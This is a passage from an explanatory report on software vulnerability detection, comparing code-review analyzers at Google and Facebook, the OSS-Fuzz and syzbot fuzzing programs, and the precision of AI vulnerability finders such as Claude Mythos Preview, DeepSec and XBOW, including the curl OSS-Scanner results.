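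This works only for checks that are almost never wrong and have a mechanical repair. For other checks, Google built Tricorder, which returned to showing warnings during code review but avoided several of the earlier mistakes. When a developer proposes a change, Tricorder runs the analyzers on it, usually within minutes, and posts their warnings beside the code. By default, most warnings appear only on lines the developer has changed. The reviewer sees them too and can click a button to request a fix, which the developer usually has to deal with before the reviewer will approve the change. As described earlier, the Tricorder team also suspends analyzers that annoy too many people.

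By January 2018, reviewers were asking for fixes to problems Tricorder had flagged more than 5,000 times a day, and authors were applying its suggested fixes about 3,000 times a day, compared with about 250 clicks a day on "not useful". Some checks also taught developers to avoid the mistakes they flagged. After Tricorder added a check for needlessly complicated C++ code, the number of violations in the whole codebase fell sharply, including in code written before the check existed.

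Google had already tried putting FindBugs warnings into code review, so its experience doesn't show that moving warnings there is enough. Tricorder also changed the analyzers, the standard of accuracy, the settings and the selection of lines, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

### How Facebook got developers to act

Facebook's experience is a cleaner comparison, because the company kept the analyzer and changed how it delivered the warnings. In 2014, according to the keynote slides *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, the Infer team ran the analyzer each night on the whole Android codebase. The team looked through the warnings and assigned problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers almost entirely ignored these warnings, as mentioned earlier.

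The team then ran Infer on each change when a developer submitted it for review. Infer compares the code before and after the change, normally reports only problems the change introduced, and posts them as comments in the review. The team aimed for this to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes on average. The fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and the share of false positives stayed the same.

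Facebook's developers gave the Infer team two reasons why code review is a better time to receive warnings. First, developers in code review are already thinking about the code in question, whereas they have to put aside their current problem and reconstruct an unfamiliar one to deal with a warning about something else. Second, the warning is more likely to be relevant to the person who receives it. The person who made a mistake in old code may have left the company, and whoever inherits the warning may have no other reason to work on that code.

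The contrast rests on only 20 to 30 assigned warnings, and nobody ran it as an experiment. The flaws also differed, since the nightly list covered code already in use, where many problems may have mattered less in practice, while the review comments covered code that no user had yet run. Facebook counts a warning in code review as fixed when the developer changes the code so that the warning goes away, which is easier in unfinished code. Some of the rise from almost zero to 70% therefore probably came from differences in the flaws rather than better timing, though it is hard to believe that all of it did.

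Lists of alarms do not always fail. Facebook's security engineers work through the full list from Zoncolan. They send each confirmed flaw to the responsible team as a task that explains how to make the code safe, and they tell Zoncolan's developers why any false alarms were wrong. About 80% of Zoncolan's reports, counting those in code review, lead to some action. The people who ignored Infer's list had other jobs and got warnings without that kind of help.

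At both companies, checks during code review worked mainly on new mistakes. A check on each change would stop a programmer from adding the photo viewer's flaw today, but would usually not report one that had been in the code for ten years. For old code, the most successful approach at either company was Google's, in which the people who ran the tool also prepared the fixes and the code's owners only had to approve them.

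### Whether other organisations could do the same

Google and Facebook could afford specialists and decide how all their developers worked. Most organisations can do neither to the same degree, so the two companies' successes may be weak evidence of how others would do.

Google's managers usually did not order engineers to use analyzers. But every change had to pass code review, and nearly everyone used the same build system, so the tools team could show analyzer results to engineers across the company. When a check was built into the compiler as an error, developers had to fix the problem before their code would compile. Google considers this uniformity a strength because a dedicated team can update the tools together with the code and the way engineers work on it.

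Only two or three people maintained Tricorder in 2015, alongside other work, but they depended on colleagues who ran the central build system. They also depended on developers elsewhere in the company, who by 2018 had written 125 of Tricorder's 146 analyzers. Facebook had whole teams of analysis experts, and says it had enough important code to justify them. A project with two volunteer maintainers could not copy either arrangement.

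Money and authority may have been necessary for success, but they were not enough, because the same companies had both when their earlier attempts failed. Google had its central systems and a FindBugs team throughout the three unsuccessful attempts. Facebook had the same experts when developers ignored Infer's list of bugs as when they fixed most of the bugs it reported in comments.

Organisations without such teams have had middling results. The five open-source projects in the Coverity study used a free service that a company hosted, and they typically acted on a little over a third of its warnings. That is about half of Infer's rate in code review, though the tools and the methods of counting differ too much for a close comparison. The projects were also large, and the researchers picked them because they used Coverity regularly, so a typical project probably does worse.

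Smaller companies are less likely to run analysis routinely. Bennett and colleagues surveyed users of security analyzers and found that 73% of those at companies with 250 or more employees ran the tools automatically when building and testing software, compared with 3 out of 11 at companies with two to nine employees. Difficulty of setup is probably not the main reason, since Beller and colleagues note that Coverity already connected to GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and to a popular automatic testing service. A small team can have warnings appear on every change without building anything like Tricorder. But it is less likely to have someone to switch off noisy checks, rewrite confusing messages and fix what the analyzer finds in old code. Without that work, the team could repeat Google's experience with FindBugs in code review.

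## What continuous fuzzing programs achieved

Fuzzers produce files that crash a program, which are much harder for developers to dismiss as false alarms than an analyzer's warnings. Their record is therefore the best available test of what happens when a tool's findings are mostly real. Google runs two large fuzzing programs, OSS-Fuzz for open-source projects and syzbot for the Linux kernel. Developers fixed 71% of OSS-Fuzz's reports within 90 days, but only 26% of syzbot's.

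### How a fuzzer finds a crash

A person tests the photo viewer by starting it and opening a file from a menu. That is too slow for a fuzzer, which may run hundreds or thousands of tests a second. Somebody therefore has to write a harness, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's generated bytes directly to the part of the program under test. In the photo viewer, that part would be the function that reads image files.

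The fuzzer then repeats a loop, described in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021). It starts with a pool of sample inputs, such as ordinary photographs. It picks one, makes a small change, such as adding one to a number, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file and reports it. Otherwise, it checks which parts of the code ran and adds the file to the pool only if the file reached code that no earlier file had reached.

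The record of which code has run is called coverage, and it greatly reduces guessing. Suppose the photo viewer looks for a caption only after finding a particular four-byte marker, which it checks one byte at a time. A fuzzer guessing blindly would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average (256^4). A fuzzer that tracks coverage detects when a file with the right first byte reaches the second check, so it keeps that file and works on the next byte. Each byte takes about 256 attempts, so the whole marker takes about 1,000, not counting changes to other parts of the file.

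Stray bytes written to unused memory may not cause a crash, so developers test a version of the program with a memory checker, which is extra code that stops the program as soon as it touches memory it should not. Other checkers catch different mistakes, such as reading memory before the program has stored anything there.

The saved file lets anyone reproduce the crash, so few reports are false alarms. *From Finding to Fixing*, by Google's Kilian and Ingram (2026), describes OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate as "near-zero". But Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of the OSS-Fuzz reports they studied as flaky, meaning the saved file did not reliably trigger the problem. Many real crashes are also of little use to an attacker. About 52% of the reports concerned faults that mainly make a program stop, hang or run out of memory. Only 2% concerned writing past the end of reserved memory, the photo viewer's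 flaw, which can let an attacker take control.

### OSS-Fuzz

Google had found thousands of vulnerabilities and other bugs by fuzzing its Chrome browser. In December 2016 it launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service, to bring fuzzing to open-source projects too, according to its *OSS-Fuzz* page.

A project can join Google's OSS-Fuzz if it has many users or is critical to the world's computing infrastructure. According to *Accepting New Projects*, Google also asks for the email address of an established contributor, who will receive the reports. The project's developers then write the harnesses and the instructions for building the program. So before the first report arrives, someone with authority over the code has asked for reports and done some work to get them.

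OSS-Fuzz automates most of the remaining work. It keeps building and fuzzing the latest version of the program. When it finds a crash, it checks whether an earlier report already covers it, shrinks the input file that triggered it while making sure the smaller file still causes the crash, and searches the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. It then files a report that only members of the project can see. From time to time it reruns the saved file on the newest version, and when the crash no longer happens, it marks the flaw as fixed.

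The report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the project has scheduled a release shortly after the deadline.

Ding and Le Goues give an example from binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. A change made between 17 and 19 December 2019 introduced an arithmetic error. OSS-Fuzz reported it on 10 January 2020 and confirmed a fix the next day. The report became public on 10 February.

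That was slightly faster than usual. Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 reports on 316 projects, dating from May 2016 to October 2020. Developers fixed 16,952 of them (71%) within 90 days and another 1,807 later, leaving 5,148 (22%) unfixed. The median fix took 5.3 days. The paper's figure of 90% for fixes within the 90-day deadline counts only flaws that were fixed.

Just over half of the unfixed reports were flaky. Developers had fixed 88% of the reports with a reliable crashing file, but only 14% of the flaky ones. The flaky reports that were fixed took a median of 43 days. Some flaky reports may not have described real flaws, since a program can time out because the test machine is busy. Even so, a developer who cannot reproduce a crash will struggle to find its cause or tell whether a repair worked.

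Developers did not always fix the most important flaws first. They fixed writes past the end of reserved memory quickly, in a median of 2.8 days. Some flaws crash a program so often that the fuzzer can hardly test the code beyond them, yet developers took a median of 12 days to fix these, compared with 4 days for others. Reports also tended to arrive in bursts, which Ding and Le Goues warn can overwhelm developers and make them defensive.

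The 71% is probably slightly too high. Unfixed reports normally stay private for 90 days, while fixed ones can become public sooner, so the last few months of data undercount unfixed flaws. The automatic check shows only that one saved file no longer crashes the program, so an incomplete fix can pass it.

According to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Very few of these vulnerabilities appear in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the reports they studied to CVE records, though thousands concerned dangerous memory errors. Security tools that rely on CVE records would not have alerted users of older versions about the rest.

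### syzbot and the Linux kernel

The kernel controls a computer's hardware and keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, for example to open a file or send data over a network. syzbot generates sequences of these calls and checks whether the kernel crashes. It needs a description of each call and the values the call accepts, instead of the harness that OSS-Fuzz needs.

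When syzbot finds a crash, it emails the kernel's developers and mailing lists. It also immediately publishes the report on an open website, as *SyzScope* (2021) describes, so developers get no private period to prepare a fix. Lbath and colleagues counted 8,387 reports from 2019 to 2023, of which developers fixed 2,168 (26%) within 90 days.

| | OSS-Fuzz | syzbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Contacts chosen by the project | Kernel maintainers and public mailing lists |
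| When reports become public | After 90 days at most, with a short grace period | Immediately |
| Median time to a fix, for flaws that developers fixed | 5 days | About three weeks since 2019 |
| Share fixed within 90 days | 71% | 26% |

The kernel's record may be better than the 26% suggests. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) reports that developers had patched 4,604, or 83%, of the roughly 5,570 bugs that syzbot had reported in six years. Lbath and colleagues count far more reports over a shorter period, so their total probably includes some that Bursey and colleagues leave out, such as reports that developers rejected as invalid.

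The kernel's developers are slower even with the flaws they do fix. In *SoK: From Crash to Patch*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs. The median time from first crash to fix was 35 days, and 13% took more than a year. Those figures include a backlog of old flaws from syzbot's first two years. Since 2019 the median has stayed at about three weeks, while the tools for finding flaws have kept improving. Part of the wait is bookkeeping. According to Google's documentation, syzbot closes a bug only when the fix has reached every kernel version it tests. This last step took about a third of the total time on average.

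### Why kernel developers fixed fewer reports

One likely reason is that OSS-Fuzz sends reports to people who signed up for them, while syzbot sends them to whoever maintains the code, whether or not they want them.

It is also often unclear who should fix a bug, because many people share responsibility for the kernel and a crash in one person's code can come from a mistake in someone else's. In one case, the kernel crashed while reading a disk's settings, but the mistake was in its security code, where a return value meant different things in different modules. Bai and colleagues found that about 10% of fixes changed code outside the directory where the crash happened. These fixes took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 for the rest.

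In the 3,371 cases that Bai and colleagues could trace from start to finish, an average of 51% of the time passed before a developer posted a first version of the repair. Visible rounds of revision took up only 4%, and other waiting for review and acceptance took up 11%. The repairs were small, with a median of five changed lines in one file. The hard part was apparently getting someone to look at the report and work out the cause, though Bai and colleagues caution that their dates show where the delay occurred but not why.

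Duplicate reports add to the work. One flaw can crash the kernel in many ways, so syzbot merges crashes that look alike. Developers investigate the same flaw several times if it merges too few, but if it merges too many, a separate flaw can stay hidden in an existing report until someone fixes the first one.

The reports also often leave a bug's severity unclear. About a quarter of the fixed bugs first appeared as something that looks harmless, such as a warning message or a hang. The fix for roughly one in nine of those changed code that protects memory. One warning in the networking code came from a length check that used the wrong piece of memory, a mistake closely related to the photo viewer's. A maintainer who ignored such warnings would usually be right, but would occasionally leave a serious vulnerability in place.

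Many of syzbot's reports also lack a reproducer, the kernel's equivalent of a crashing file and the proof that makes fuzzing persuasive. Bai and colleagues found that even among fixed bugs, 27% had no reproducer. In June 2026, for example, syzbot reported that networking code was reading memory the kernel had already released, but it could not yet reproduce the error. Google's *Reporting kernel bugs*, a guide for users of the same fuzzer, warns that bugs without reproducers are "way less likely" to get attention. Reproducers can also mislead developers. According to *Syzbot* (2023), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a single reproducer may trigger several unrelated bugs, and a search for the change that caused a bug may instead find one that only exposed it.

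Maintainers complained about the reports themselves. In March 2018, Vyukov (2018) announced a website that listed the open bugs, partly because reports were getting lost on the kernel's main mailing list (*syzbot dashboard*). Torvalds (2018), who leads the kernel's development, replied that the website might finally make the reports useful, because syzbot had been sending "an absolutely huge illegible email that nobody can read". Another kernel maintainer, Ts'o, later described confusion over why syzbot had separate websites for Android and the main kernel. These complaints resemble those about static analyzers, even though most of the crashes syzbot reported were real.

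### Why the two fix rates are not a controlled comparison

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot differ in much more than how they deliver reports. Their figures cover different years, and the researchers counted reports differently. Kernel flaws are also probably harder to repair. Many depend on the exact timing of several tasks running at once, and such flaws lacked a reproducer about twice as often as other flaws. A bad repair can also stop the whole machine from starting.

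The projects also chose whether to join OSS-Fuzz. Developers who volunteer for fuzzing probably care more about security than most and have more time for it, so they might have fixed many of the flaws even if they had received the reports without signing up. If OSS-Fuzz sent reports to projects that had not asked for them, its fix rate would probably fall.

Syzbot fuzzes both Linux and the BSD kernels, which belong to a separate family of operating systems, so comparing its results for the two removes some of these differences. Ruohonen and Rindell (2019), in *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development*, found over 800 unresolved crashes across these kernels, and found that BSD developers fixed crashes faster than Linux developers did. Ding and Le Goues cite median fix times of 38 days for Linux and under 20 for the BSD kernels.

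Repair times vary even more within Linux, even for bugs reported by the same tool. Bai and colleagues found a median of 6 days, close to the OSS-Fuzz median, for io_uring, a system for reading and writing data quickly. The median was 212 days for BPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel after strict safety checks. They observe that the fast areas tend to have one responsive maintainer or repairs that affect little other code.

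### Code that fuzzers never tested

The fix rates cover only flaws that fuzzers could reach. The largest obstacle to reaching more was the human work of setting up the fuzzing. A harness has to call the program correctly and supply whatever the code needs, so writing one usually takes someone who knows the program.

In 2017 Google acknowledged that joining OSS-Fuzz and fixing what it found was "often a significant amount of work" for maintainers who might be working in their spare time. It began paying projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 in total for doing this work thoroughly. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* later offered up to $5,000 for joining. SecurityWeek reported that Google also planned to invite the developers of critical projects to take part. Evidently, offering a free service that found real flaws was not enough to attract every important project.

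Joining a fuzzing program did not guarantee good testing either. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a security researcher's audit of GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops. The researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities, even though OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which together reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 139.

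The researcher argues that many developers treat fuzzing as a checklist item and assume that Google is protecting them once they have joined OSS-Fuzz. Some projects had stopped building correctly, so OSS-Fuzz was not testing them.

Other code was outside the tested program. Evince, a document viewer that came with the Ubuntu operating system, used the Poppler library to display PDF files. Poppler had 16 harnesses that reached about 60% of its code. Evince also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, but OSS-Fuzz's build left that library out. The GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that it could let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened a malicious file.

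syzbot had the same problem with its descriptions of system calls. Vyukov told kernel developers that if syzbot was finding no bugs in their part of the kernel, the likeliest explanation was that it was not testing that part. Bursey and colleagues later measured the effect by working out, for 559 bugs, the earliest date on which syzbot could have found each one. On average, the bugs had existed for 331 days before syzbot was able to reach them. More computing power would not have found them during that time.

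Code can still contain a flaw after a fuzzer has run it thousands of times. The GitHub researcher describes a web server function that divides by zero only when a number in the request is exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying that number, and because every line had already run, the coverage figure gave no indication that more testing was needed. Fuzzers can also miss flaws because they limit the size of each file and the time for each test. One real vulnerability, in a library that reads structured text files, needs an input of more than two gigabytes, but a popular fuzzer limits inputs to one megabyte.

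### Why each further flaw costs more

Fuzzers find some flaws quickly and then slow down. Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz detected the typical new flaw within five days of its introduction. They connect this pattern to *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), in which Böhme and Falk argue that a fuzzer can find the same flaws twice as fast with twice as many machines, but that finding a steadily growing number of new flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

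Suppose, for example, that one generated file in a million triggers a program's easiest flaw, one in two million triggers the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on. A fuzzer that tries a million files a day would typically find the first flaw in about a day. Each doubling of the machines would add roughly one more flaw in the same time, so finding the tenth that quickly would take 512 million files a day, and the twentieth about 524 billion.

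This can favour defenders. Once they have fixed the easy flaws, an attacker with the same fuzzer and harnesses also needs exponentially more computing power to keep finding new ones. But an attacker who writes a harness for neglected code can start with easy flaws again. In GStreamer, for example, an outsider could test some of the 81% of the code that OSS-Fuzz had missed. Böhme and Falk's result applies to running the same kind of fuzzer for longer, so it does not imply that a different method, such as an AI model reading the code, would face the same exponential growth.

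### What AI-written harnesses have changed

Language models can ease the main bottleneck by writing harnesses. According to Kilian and Ingram, Google showed in 2023 that AI could write and improve harnesses with less effort from maintainers, and this helped OSS-Fuzz test more code and find new vulnerabilities, including in OpenSSL. Bai and colleagues describe a similar tool for the kernel, KernelGPT, which writes the system call descriptions that previously required an expert. Pesoli and colleagues list harness writing among the tasks that language models make cheaper for defenders, but they argue this from the cost structure and do not measure the saving.

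Fuzzing still requires some manual work. The GitHub researcher who audited GStreamer inspected coverage reports by hand and wrote harnesses to fill the gaps, and hoped that AI agents would soon take over these tasks. Google's examples show that AI-written harnesses can find flaws that earlier ones missed, but they don't show how many neglected projects now have good coverage.

Harnesses that take little effort to write could also weaken two of OSS-Fuzz's strengths. A badly written harness can cause false alarms, for example by calling the photo viewer's caption function without first reserving the memory it needs. The resulting crash would come from a mistake in the harness and could never happen to a user. Outsiders can also now fuzz a project whose developers have never shown interest in fuzzing, which would put those developers in much the same position as the kernel maintainers who receive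 syzbot's reports.

Google has responded by trying to reduce the work of fixing bugs as well. In July 2026 it began attaching repairs written by CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent, to some OSS-Fuzz reports. According to Kilian and Ingram, the agent looks for the cause of a crash, writes a repair, and checks that the program still builds, passes its tests and no longer crashes. During the trial period, Google's engineers also review each repair before the project sees it. The service covers memory errors in C and C++ programs, and Google respects the policies of projects that refuse AI-written code.

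The same approach may help the kernel less. Bai and colleagues gave 80 difficult kernel crashes to 13 AI repair setups, including agents built on recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best setup correctly repaired five. A model that was told which file and function to change repaired only two. The researchers chose crashes for which the human developers' first repair had needed revision, and most of the AI systems could not build and test their repairs as CodeMender does. The results are therefore a poor guide to ordinary bugs, but they suggest that people will still have to work out the repair in the kernel's hardest cases.

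## How AI vulnerability finders work and how often they are right

AI vulnerability finders can produce files that crash a program, as fuzzers do. They also read the code, so they can look for flaws that never cause a crash. Most bugs the best systems report are real, but these systems are much less reliable at telling which bugs are vulnerabilities.

### From a pile of files to a report

A model cannot take in a large program at once, so developers surround it with ordinary software that gives it files, runs commands for it and records what it finds. They call this software a harness too, although it does much more than a fuzzer's harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, describe one such system, an open-source scanner called DeepSec. They used it to test 24 combinations of model and harness on a program that forwards requests to AI models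 from several companies. Nobody had published the program's vulnerabilities, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

DeepSec first searches the code for simple text patterns to pick out the files most likely to contain a flaw, about 150 in this test. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a harness helps the model map the whole codebase and then start many agents to scan parts of it.

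Next, an agent reads a batch of files and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. In the photo viewer, it would notice that the caption's length comes from the image file, then search the other functions for a check of that length against 256. If it finds none, it has a suspected flaw, much like an analyzer's warning.

The agent can then test the suspicion by opening a photograph with an oversized caption. If nothing happens, it can change the file and try again, or drop the idea. Pesoli and colleagues describe how Mozilla built its system on its fuzzing equipment so that agents could create and run such tests. DeepSec's agents are only allowed to read the code, so the same model rechecks each finding in a new session and drops it if it cannot describe a concrete attack. Galea Curmi and Wilde added a review by a model from a different family, and then a working demonstration of each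 new flaw.

Before writing its final reports, the system also has to remove duplicates. This is hard because two agents may describe the same missing check in different words and point to different lines, while a single report may combine several mistakes. Galea Curmi and Wilde call this matching the hardest part of scaling up their study. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, mainly because many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings.

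The instructions in the harness can matter as much as the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde replaced a short prompt with DeepSec's full instructions, which list about 27 kinds of flaw and explain how to avoid false alarms. With the full instructions, the model GLM-5.1 found 71.5 confirmed vulnerabilities per run instead of 30.5, but the share of its reports that were false rose from 13% to 28%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found only slightly more vulnerabilities (86.5 instead of 80), and its share of false reports fell from 10% to 6.5%. A precision figure therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, not to the model alone.

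### What running the program proves

The analyzer in the earlier example printed 80 true warnings and 999 false ones, so about 7% of its warnings were correct. Suppose an agent tries to build a file that crashes the program for each of the 1,079 warnings. It succeeds for 60 of the 80 real flaws, and for five of the false alarms it produces a crash that could never happen to a user. If it reports only the 65 warnings that led to a crash, 92% of its reports are correct.

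The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of true reports for each false one:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of real flaws that pass ÷ share of false alarms that pass)

In the example, the odds before the test are 80 to 999, or about 0.08. The test passes 75% of real flaws and 0.5% of false alarms, which multiplies the odds by 150 and brings them to 12 to 1. Most of the gain comes from rejecting false alarms. If the agent could build a crashing file for all 80 real flaws, the odds would improve only to 16 to 1, while halving the number of false alarms that pass would double them to 24 to 1. The drawback is that the agent leaves out the 20 real flaws it could not demonstrate.

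Few false alarms pass because the test depends on what the program does rather than on the model's opinion. Writing outside reserved memory is a mistake in any program, so a memory checker can detect it without information about the program's purpose. This makes memory errors the easiest kind of flaw to confirm. They also make up about two-thirds of the CVE records listed on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, a public page that tracks the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

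Confirmation works worst when a flaw depends on what the software is meant to allow. Suppose the photo viewer can also share albums through web links. An agent can easily show that a stranger with the link can open an album without a password, but this is a flaw only if the developers did not intend it. The agent cannot test for that, so it has to infer their intention from documentation, comments and the rest of the code, and sometimes nobody has written it down.

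Most of the vulnerabilities in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study resembled the shared album more than the missing length check. Of the 265 they confirmed, 68 were ways around a program's own restrictions, and 55 could make a program send requests to an address it should not contact. For one of those 55, a test on a local copy showed that the program would contact an address chosen by the sender without checking it. Such a test proves what the program does, but the researchers acknowledge that maintainers may have accepted some of these risks knowingly, or may block the attacks with protections outside the code, such as a firewall.

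### Precision figures since 2025

The table shows how often the findings of several AI systems proved correct, and who decided.

| Date | System | Share correct | Findings judged | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | XBOW | 72% | 886 closed reports | The bug bounty programs that received them |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 90.6% | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | Six security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
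| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSec | 94.5% | About 53 per run, in two runs | A second AI model and a working demonstration |
| November 2026 | Mythos Preview and other Claude models | 94.2% | 6,376 findings of all severities | Six security firms |

The company XBOW built an agent that finds flaws in websites and online services. It sent the agent's reports through HackerOne, where organisations pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The recipients judged the reports, which makes this the most demanding test in the table. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, as Lbath and colleagues note, so the agent's own precision was probably lower than 72%.

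Anthropic's figures come from much larger samples, but the company chose the security firms, and it counts true positives differently than the recipients would. In its figure for November, Anthropic counts a finding as a "true positive" if a firm confirms that the problem is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code. Anthropic warns that the number of true positives is only one indication of the program's effect, and considers the number of fixes more reliable.

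In June 2026, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details behind them. Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Once the company publishes a finding, anyone can check that the text matches the fingerprint, which makes it hard to alter a report afterwards. But outsiders cannot recalculate the precision from the ledger, because it omits the findings that the firms rejected.

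In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined the ledger about five months after the project began. Garrity found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings while maintainers had fixed 202, and questioned Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% were correct. The withdrawals are weak evidence against that claim, because Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was wrong, but also if it duplicated a known problem or if somebody edited the details and so created a new fingerprint.

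Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is stronger evidence of a problem. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The security firms had seen the same tendency in May, when they confirmed that 1,587 of the 1,752 findings were real but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4% of the 1,752) were high or critical.

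The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is notable because anyone can download the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde applied a strict standard, counting a report as false if a reviewer rejected it or could not decide, or if nobody could demonstrate the flaw. But the sample is small and comes from one program, no maintainer judged the reports, and the model had already discarded findings that failed its own second check.

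The judges, the software and the counting rules all changed between the table's 72% and 94%, so the table does not show steady progress. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured progress more cleanly by running successive models through the same steps on the same code. The share of false reports fell from 26% for an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 5.5% for the later one, and from 28% for GLM-5.1 to 15% for GLM-5.3. But it rose from 12% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 16% for its successor, Opus 5, which found about 50% more vulnerabilities. The later DeepSeek version found fewer vulnerabilities than the earlier one, 50 per run compared with 69.

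### A survey of more than 50,000 sources

Lbath and colleagues tried to establish what AI systems could do, and when, from a collection of 53,057 papers, company reports, news articles and maintainers' accounts. They considered four tasks: finding vulnerabilities, confirming them, repairing them and checking the repairs. For each, they asked how much of the work people still had to do, how often the results were correct, who could use the system and how good the evidence was.

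Their autonomy scale runs from zero to five and resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At level three, the agent plans and carries out the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck. At level four, it needs no help with each target, although people may check the results afterwards. At level five, it also chooses its own targets. A system must be right more than half the time to reach any level. The researchers call its results "expert" if they hold up as often as an expert's would. Where nobody has published a rate for experts, the threshold is about 90%. Their highest grade requires the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

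AI agents did most of the reading and scoring. After screening, a small model ranked the relevant sources, and agents running on Claude models read the 1,100 most important in full. The agents had to support each score with a quotation, and a program confirmed that 99.6% of the quotations appeared in the sources. Separate agents then argued for higher and lower scores. Two of the researchers also scored the 16 combinations of task and access, and agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy for only ten. They wrote down their preferred rules and had the agents score everything again, after which they agreed on 15. Some of that improvement presumably came from giving the agents the researchers' preferences, which makes the scores more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

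The main result is that by November 2026 agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities without help, at expert precision, at every level of access. XBOW had reached level four by June 2025, but with less than expert precision. In August 2025, an agent for Android apps reached expert precision, with 97% of its reported flaws confirmed. Mythos Preview reached expert precision on heavily examined code in May 2026. That same month, a security firm tested Aikido Attack, a commercial product open to the public, and judged 96% of its findings correct. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached the same grade in October, but the evidence for this is Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of one program.

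Many of the sources are reports by the companies that built the systems. Lbath and colleagues therefore gave the lowest evidence grade to claims supported only by the developer's word, the middle grade to reports with details that others could check, and the highest to results that an independent party had confirmed. Excluding the lowest-graded claims removes XBOW, which moves the date of the first unaided discovery from June to August 2025, but it changes little else in the record of finding and confirming flaws. However, the middle grade includes developers' own reports, and the survey treats the Mythos Preview result as independently confirmed even though Anthropic selected the firms and published the figure. The evidence for AI-written repairs is weaker than the evidence for finding and confirming flaws.

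The survey also records the best result any system has achieved, which may be far better than what an ordinary user would get. Of the 24 combinations that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, only five had a false-report rate below 10%, and the worst had a rate of 34.5%.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Someone who asks whether a bug exists can get a very different answer from someone who asks whether it is a vulnerability. The clearest example comes from curl, a program and library that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. In late October 2026, its maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects with its models. On 5 November, they received an automatic email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers concluded about them:

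| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), which is close to the precision of the best systems in the earlier table. But only 11% of the reports identified actual vulnerabilities. The one report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

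The scan was probably a harder test than most, because Anthropic's system had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and the curl project had recently begun to treat more of the least serious reports as ordinary bugs. But the same project also judged other reporters' findings, and only about 43% of the reports it received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs. Results can be much better elsewhere. Lbath and colleagues cite a 97% confirmation rate for reports at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

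Separately from the 45 findings, an Anthropic researcher had used OSS Scanner earlier in the autumn to find a flaw in curl that Stenberg, who leads the project, called one of the project's worst in a long time. A malicious server could in principle use the flaw to run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file, although the necessary conditions were hard to meet.

The same kind of mistake had appeared in a smaller scan that spring. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts how someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the results to the project. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to SecurityWeek, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were issues that curl's documentation already described.

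A model can demonstrate that a bug exists without establishing whether an attacker could use it. If a photo viewer crashes only when its owner types a 300-character name into a settings window, the crash looks as convincing as one an attacker could cause, but only the owner can trigger it. Stenberg says that many AI reports about curl involve strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. He notes that human reporters also misjudge which bugs attackers could use.

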